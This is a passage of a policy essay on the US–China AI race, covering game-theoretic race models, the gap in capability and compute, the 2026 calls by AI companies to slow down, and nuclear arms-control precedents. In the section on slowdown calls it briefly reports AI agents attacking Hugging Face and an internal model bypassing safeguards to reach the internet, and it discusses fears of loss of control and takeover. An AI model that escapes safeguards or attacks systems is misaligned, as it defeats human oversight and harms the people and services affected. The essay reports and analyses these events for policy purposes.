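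Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. Cooperation is easier to sustain if steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime and AGI still seems remote. As AGI gets closer, the benefit of finishing first matters more and the fear of later punishment matters less, because there may not be a later round. If this is right, two governments that wait for proof that the technology is decisive will find it harder to agree.

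*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong by an author who teaches philosophy, calculates how likely doom must be for the race to become a stag hunt. The threshold is a 10 percent chance if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay values mutual restraint at zero. Counting a benefit from peace, as the example above does, would lower the thresholds.

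*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, treats the risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology as cumulative. Together, they could give rivals a reason to cooperate on non-proliferation. Of these models, this one is the most relevant to a non-proliferation agreement because it includes the spread of the technology among the risks.

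### How much safety a racer gives up

A developer can be slightly or very careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that allows for this, and much of the later work builds on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

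A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Since safety can change a team's score in the race by at most 1, μ measures how much skill matters relative to safety. When μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins and skimping on safety gains little, but when μ is small, a less skilled team can win by being reckless.

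Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The n teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the reduction also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop reducing safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at s = μ/(en).

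The calculation changes if every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader has safety level s and a lead of Δ, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. With a lead of 0.2, that means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster under total enmity (e = 1), or a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance at an enmity of 0.25.

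In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas below hold when μ is small enough that even the most careful winner falls short of complete safety.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

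Putting numbers into the model, with the longer formulas that Armstrong and colleagues give for larger μ, produces these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

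Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every version. More teams usually make it more dangerous. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can raise the risk, as in the first row of the table (from 33 to 42 percent), or lower it, as in the last row (from 78 to 67 percent).

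A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only when it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as skill matters more (as μ grows). When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes big risks if a rival is close behind. So knowing a rival's progress raises the danger when enmity is high and skill matters, and can lower it when enmity is low and taking risks greatly improves a team's chance of winning.

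This matters for inspections, since an inspector who confirms that China is keeping an agreement may also learn how far its laboratories have got. That news would calm people down if China were two years behind, but alarm them if it were only two weeks behind. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled uncertainty and information in technology races, and Abraham and colleagues cite their work as an example of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Openness may therefore help on balance, but negotiators shouldn't assume that it always does.

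Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. That seems wrong for the worst disasters, because a country that loses a race still exists. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses accepts none. They ask how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe win, for pausing to be the better choice.

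Roussel and colleagues' formulas compare the harm of a catastrophe with the value of winning. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that each would pause even if the other raced. These figures assume that both states are fairly confident about what it takes to build superintelligence. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing makes less sense when states are less sure how much progress they need to win.

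In the model, the two states can also make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both behaved alike, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then pauses, while the follower races because recklessness is its only real chance of catching up. An agreement between them would have to give the follower some other reason to hold back.

The model comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This affiliation has no bearing on the mathematics, but it may have influenced the paper's optimism about politics. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing mostly open letters, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues note that President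 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

### Whether the reasons to race are reasons to cooperate

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence while accepting two assumptions behind the case for it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this. The paper examines what else would follow from these assumptions.

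A rival that understood the stakes would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. Losing control of the system would also be catastrophic, since anything able to defeat every army on Earth could defeat its owner's army too. Control would be especially hard to keep because an advantage that large would probably require AI to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop new safety methods. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

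Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to.

Racing can be rational. In a hypothetical case, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk. To change this decision, an agreement would need to bring the 20 percent chance below 10 percent, but it wouldn't need to make China completely trustworthy.

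The argument works best against someone who accepts all of it. A president can believe AI offers a large advantage and dismiss the danger without contradiction, because the size of the advantage doesn't by itself determine how likely an accident is. Katzke and Futerman say a larger advantage makes an accident more likely, and they may well be right, but they deliberately take no position on how likely it is.

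A government may also hurry for ordinary reasons, such as wanting better cyber defences or quicker planning, without expecting to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman distinguish this general competition from a race to superintelligence and don't claim that the general competition is self-defeating. Most current military agents belong to the general competition. A better targeting agent offers a modest advantage, and the worst accident it could cause is usually modest too. Rivals building such agents could well face a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need some way to detect and punish cheating. Agents connected to nuclear forces are different, because the gain from having them slightly earlier is small compared with the harm of an accidental nuclear war.

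### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A serious argument for racing is that a larger lead leaves more time for safety work. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first, while a country that is a week ahead has almost no time to test. On this view, the careful side should get as far ahead as it can and then use part of its lead for safety. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favours this approach, as writing in 2024 that an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful" to him.

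The formula Δ/e partly supports the reply. Doubling the leader's advantage doubles its safety level, up to the maximum. But halving enmity has the same effect, and some ways of gaining a lead are likely to increase enmity. If the United States doubled its lead by withholding chips, and China's hostility led both sides to fear each other's success twice as much, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

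In that model, teams also receive their capability at random and give up nothing to get it. A real country has to do something to gain its lead. If it skips tests, it will have a system early but understand it poorly, and may need the whole lead to do the testing it skipped.

A lead can also be lost to espionage. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and that a spy who copies a model's weights could, at little cost, erase a lead that took years to build. Their argument about war also implies that a lead long enough to be useful for safety may frighten the rival into using force. A rival that thinks it can still win has less reason to attack, but in a race that close the leader has no time to spare for safety work.

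Advocates of a lead are probably right that a comfortable leader can be more careful than a desperate one. They would be more convincing if they said beforehand how much of the lead they would give up for testing, and which tests they would run. Without that commitment, an official who is asked to slow down can always answer that the lead isn't big enough yet.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes another defence of speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because rivalry leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps mainly fears a war that starts from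 a misunderstanding, while Brundage also fears accidents and misuse. A faster race could make such a war less likely but accidents and misuse more likely, though it is hard to see why governments in a hurry would also become more open.

### Companies race too

Most of these models treat a country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that governments guide the choice, and they leave out the tactics of individual firms. But companies build nearly all the leading American AI models, and they compete with one another as well as with China. Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, saying this was necessary to win the race to AGI. Brundage thinks companies are already visibly cutting corners.

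Competition between American companies weakens the argument that a lead over China gives them time to work on safety. An American company may be a year ahead of every Chinese one but only a few weeks ahead of another American company. The country then has a lead, but any American company that slows down risks falling behind its domestic rivals.

Companies also have less to lose from a disaster than countries do. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so other people bear most of the harm. If a company in the worked example counted a catastrophe as a loss of 20 instead of 100, it would race against a restrained rival until p reached about 17 percent, almost four times the threshold for a country. This limit on losses doesn't protect owners from a disaster that kills everyone, but even then personal motives can differ from national ones. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented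 that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see a fast race as the difference between dying and living almost forever.

Politicians have their own contests, which Roussel and colleagues call nested games. Their example is an American party that faces a presidential election every four years. The benefits of speed may come before the next election and any accident after it, so a policy that is bad for the country can still make sense for the politicians who choose it.

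Restraint is still possible. Companies, unlike countries, have a government above them. If Congress required every American developer to run the same tests, no American company would fall behind another by running them. Domestic law can solve the prisoner's dilemma between American firms, and Chinese law could do the same for Chinese firms.

Foreign competition, however, gives companies and their allies an argument against such laws. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. An agreement with China would greatly weaken that argument. But the US government would first have to be able to control its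 own companies, because China has little reason to accept a promise that American firms are free to ignore.

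## How far the United States and China are racing

A mistaken belief in a race can be enough to start one, so it matters whether the United States and China are racing, and for what. They might be competing to build the most capable general AI, to equip their armed forces with it, or to spread it through their economies. Commentators often cite evidence of one contest as proof of another.

### What the two governments want

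The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is headed "Winning the Race". It opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the White House says the country is already in a race to achieve it. The plan's three parts cover faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security.

It is less clear how anyone would know the race was over. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces and comments on a passage in which the White House argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The White House compares the effort to the space race. The space race had a rough endpoint in the Moon landing of 1969, but a country with the largest AI industry could lose that position the following year.

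China set its own goal earlier, in the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The government aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it told civilian and military developers to share technology. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to a US congressional committee in April 2026, says both this plan and a newer programme, "AI Plus", are meant to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services.

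China's State Council, its cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 with the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) reports that the government expects AI agents and new smart devices to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027. A government with that target is unlikely to sign a general ban on AI agents, but it could give up a few military uses and still meet the target.

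The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, is more combative. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Meicen Sun, a researcher interviewed there, recalls that five years ago Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Some of the new urgency is probably defensive. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips.

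Both governments want to lead, but China's AI Plus targets measure how widely AI is used. Plans are also weak evidence of how governments behave, because governments write them partly to impress their own officials and investors, and neither country would publish its most sensitive military aims.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index, and only American models have topped it since 2023. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, has measured individual Chinese models. The Next Web (2026) reports a comparison from Stanford University's AI Index that uses Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. ChinaTalk's article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) cites a compute estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

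| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Models that companies have not released |
| Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months | Other Chinese models |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | The country that made the model |
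| Arena scores, March 2026 (The Next Web) | 1,503 for the best American model, 1,464 for the best Chinese one | Long tasks that an agent does alone |
| AI compute of the top laboratories (ChinaTalk) | About 16 times as much in the United States | How well each laboratory uses it |

A lag measured in months is less exact than it looks because models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have matching scores, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January and its successor scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind the January model but only three months behind the July one. Drawing a straight line between the American scores gives a lag of six months. Averaging over many models removes some of this error.

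Under the formula behind Arena's scores, the 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage in a short chat, but an agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step can be far more reliable over a hundred steps. Headlines reported the gap as only 2.7 percent, which means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6 percent.

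The figures in months also differ. Open-weight models lag by four months, which would suggest that China has nearly caught up if the best of them are Chinese. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that it hasn't. Four to nine months seems a fair guess for public models. The four-month figure matters more for an agreement meant to keep agents from spreading, because anyone can download open-weight models.

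Unreleased models probably widen the American lead. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the lead for them, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. A government that wanted the most capable military agents would presumably ask for the unreleased models first.

### Chips, money and imitation

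American laboratories have 16 times the compute of Chinese laboratories. IFP estimates that this advantage alone would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about half that. It attributes the difference mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and estimates that distillation has shortened the lead by about 6.5 months.

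The ChinaTalk article instead describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides behind another to save effort. They can also wait until good training data becomes cheap, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives an older example, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower a lot of wasted effort.

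In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with its models to copy their skills. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic claims early evidence shows that this cuts the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99 percent. If that is true, and IFP is right about how much distillation helps, the gap should grow noticeably in 2027. If it stays at seven months, Chinese laboratories were probably doing more of the work themselves than IFP assumed.

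Chip production is harder to measure. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which appears to date from before 2026, judged that Huawei could make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, but relied on wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) from the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was trying to replace those wafers, but the paper did not expect it to succeed soon enough to matter by 2027. The paper expected the American lead to survive even if China pooled almost all its compute. It counted Huawei's TSMC-based chips in its estimate of Chinese compute and assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its chip sanctions poorly. SMIC may have improved since then.

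American companies have far more money as well. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Z.ai, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, was worth $7 billion in total when it listed in January, according to CAISI. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI from their other businesses, and state support doesn't appear in a share price.

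These measures describe companies and are much less informative about armed forces, which may have weaker models than the companies or fail to use the ones they have. Running a military planning agent also takes far less compute than training its model. The United States could therefore be well ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in useful military agents, and China could be relatively stronger in military agents than in research.

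### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up their forces or military budgets at an abnormal rate, and spending on military AI was then too small to qualify. He saw AI as a general technology that armed forces were adopting, as they had once adopted computers. He still worried that competition would push them to field systems before testing them properly.

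Military competition has become much more intense since 2021, as the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models and the Chinese tenders for DeepSeek's models show. China does not publish what the People's Liberation Army spends on AI, so outsiders can't apply Scharre's budget test to both countries. Scharre's worry about testing still looks justified, given Hegseth's memorandum.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, criticised the claim that the United States and China are racing to build AGI or superintelligence. He found little evidence that China's leaders had committed to that goal, as opposed to using AI throughout the economy. He argued that the claim itself does harm, because it weakens the case for regulation and could push China into the race it describes.

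Much of what Beijing has done since supports his view, including AI Plus, which followed within months. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a strategy built on cheap, openly published models and industrial use. When factories use AI, they generate data that developers can use to improve it, which leads to more use. The commission fears that American companies will keep a narrow lead in capability but lose users worldwide. That is a serious commercial threat, but a country can win customers without building superintelligence first.

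There is also evidence that China is racing to build advanced AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has named AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and spoke of superintelligence. Alibaba's alleged copying focused on software engineering and long tasks, skills that agents need. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. The state could redirect its companies quickly if it decided that AGI mattered more than adoption.

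On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China's government is putting adoption first. Some Chinese laboratories seem to be trying to build the most advanced models, and the armed forces seem to use what those laboratories produce. The government's focus on adoption is only partly reassuring, because a country that uses agents widely will also have the people and software to build military ones. A secret Chinese project seems unlikely to overtake the American companies for now, mostly because it would need a great many chips.

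In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes that a lead in AI would be decisive. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities count, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Factories, energy, minerals, engineers and logistics matter too, and China is strong in several of these. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also doubts that the United States could control an AI powerful enough to make these irrelevant.

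### The calls to slow down

American companies held back some of their own work in 2026, so rivalry alone probably did not decide the pace. The public debate began on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted to slow down.

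Amodei's essay links to an open letter that is also called "Pacing the frontier." He uses the phrase to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators check that they do. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. His plan eventually needs China as a partner, but he also wants the United States to keep its lead, so competition with China is a reason not to slow down too much.

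Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it did so after an internal model bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet, and that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI paused when it did because of the security failure, despite the disadvantage against its rivals.

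Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Yet even without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

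According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would equal between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller because, according to UA.News, smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had plenty of money to wait.

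Domestic competition was a more immediate pressure than China. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become on the same day that Amodei's second essay came out. OpenAI also asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones, which is a reason for standards even without competition from China.

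Some critics think the companies are fuelling the race they complain about. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to set an example on safety by being among the leaders gives other companies a reason to speed up too. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes the example does more good than harm. A six-week delay at one company can't settle the matter, especially while Google continues.

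### Trump's refusal and what a slowdown would cost

Trump rejected the idea within days of the first essay. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he told Nvidia's chief executive that the United States must beat China, called the safety fears a "hoax" and suggested that the critics might be helping China. His argument depends little on the rivalry, because if the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down regardless of what China does.

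Trump's record on chips also suggests mixed motives. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the United States must win the race whatever the consequences. His government has since tightened the rules. Trump would favor fast growth anyway, but rivalry with China probably strengthens that preference. It also gives him an argument to use with people who distrust Beijing as he does but are less confident about AI.

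Whether a slowdown would give China the lead is partly a factual question. The ChinaTalk article considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American companies accept limits on compute or on using AI to automate research. In the other, they keep developing new models but test them for longer before release.

Limits on compute would shorten the United States' lead, though by less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose about three months, because sixteenfold is four doublings. This estimate is rough, and a limit on automated research could shorten the lead further if recursive self-improvement speeds up.

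Delaying releases might barely weaken the United States' position relative to China. If copying American models saves Chinese laboratories six months, and American laboratories hold their models back for another six, Chinese laboratories must wait six months longer for new models to copy. The author concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without waiting for an agreement with China. This is persuasive for modest limits, but it depends heavily on IFP's estimate of how much China copies. Holding back releases also does not slow what companies build and use internally, where Amodei sees the greatest danger.

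### Beijing's refusal

China's government also rejected the calls. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* quotes the foreign ministry's warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global rules for AI. The *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, accused Amodei of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold China back. The accusation is unfair to his safety concerns, but he does combine them with a demand for tighter export controls. China is behind and short of chips, so it has an obvious reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the side that is ahead.

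Beijing has publicly warned about the dangers of AI, which Trump dismisses. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes an essay in which the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. China's internet regulator also published an updated safety framework that covers more sophisticated cyberattacks and the possible loss of human control.

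*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), published on 3 December, describes continued refusal to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong. The speakers were senior advisers and academics, not the country's leaders. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked AI institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace.

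Economic growth and the supply of chips seem to explain the pace of China's AI development better than fear of losing a race to superintelligence does. American progress also affects the pace, because Chinese laboratories learn from it. Rivalry mainly explains why Beijing distrusts the request to slow down.

Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong called for mandatory reporting of incidents. Amodei proposed a waiting period to address a similar danger, AI that improves itself faster than people can follow. The two countries therefore agree more on which systems to restrict than on how fast AI as a whole should advance, and an agreement limited to those systems would not require either to give up its economic plans.

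## What nuclear arms control teaches and where the comparison fails

Washington and Moscow agreed to limit some nuclear weapons while continuing to build others, so people who want narrow limits on AI often start with the nuclear record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from that record. The record covers several very different arrangements, and AI proposals often borrow from all of them at once.

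### The failed plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed giving the technology to an international authority. The authority would own or manage every activity that could lead directly to a bomb, including uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

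Most of the plan came from a group of American advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs. They therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. Baruch added the punishments and the rule against vetoes.

The Soviet Union mainly objected to the order of the steps. Baruch's plan would have made Moscow open its mines and factories while the Americans still had bombs and a large say in when the controls were good enough. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and work out controls later, which would have left the Americans disarmed with no way to check that nobody else was arming. Moscow also expected Western countries to dominate the authority and did not want foreign inspectors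 travelling around a closed country. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition stopped it in the Security Council.

Better diplomacy might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. But the quarrel over who goes first could easily arise again over AI. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to open its data centres while American companies kept their best models and Washington decided when to relax its export controls. An agreement in which both sides give something up at each stage would have a better chance.

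### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, was less ambitious. It left nuclear industries under national control and allowed the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons if they joined. In return, they had to promise not to help anyone else get them. All other members promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

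In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that every member, including the nuclear powers, would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The promise has no deadline, and many of them feel cheated by it. A member can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

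The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two hostile powers can act together to keep a technology from others. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, even though the United States was bombing North Vietnam and the Soviet Union was arming it. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and the Soviets were especially afraid of a West German one. Washington and Beijing could have a similar interest in keeping AI agents that can hack away from third countries and criminals. But both superpowers already had large arsenals when they wrote the treaty, so they gave up little by denying the bomb to others.

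### Counting plutonium and uranium

The IAEA's accounting and inspections, called safeguards, begin with a government declaring how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with their own measurements. If the records show that 100 kg went into a store and 10 kg came out, the inspectors expect to find 90 kg. They also leave seals and cameras behind so that nobody can move material unnoticed between visits.

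The agency judges how much missing material would matter by using a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It also sets a standard goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
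|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises the share of it in the uranium. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel is enriched to perhaps 4 percent, so 1,875 kg of uranium in that fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and it would need much more enrichment to be usable in a bomb.

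This counting is inexact. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so the agency also needs the seals and cameras.

A worse weakness of safeguards until the 1990s was that inspectors mostly checked the sites and material that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and had regular inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a large secret weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem with undeclared data centres.

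### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union did not rely on the IAEA to monitor each other's weapons, and for a long time they could not agree on inspectors at all. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and Moscow had reason to fear that inspectors would also spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed on-site inspections.

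Satellites made it possible to limit weapons without inspectors. In the agreements of 1972, each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but its photographs don't show how many warheads are inside a missile. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, which they could count, rather than the warheads that would do the damage.

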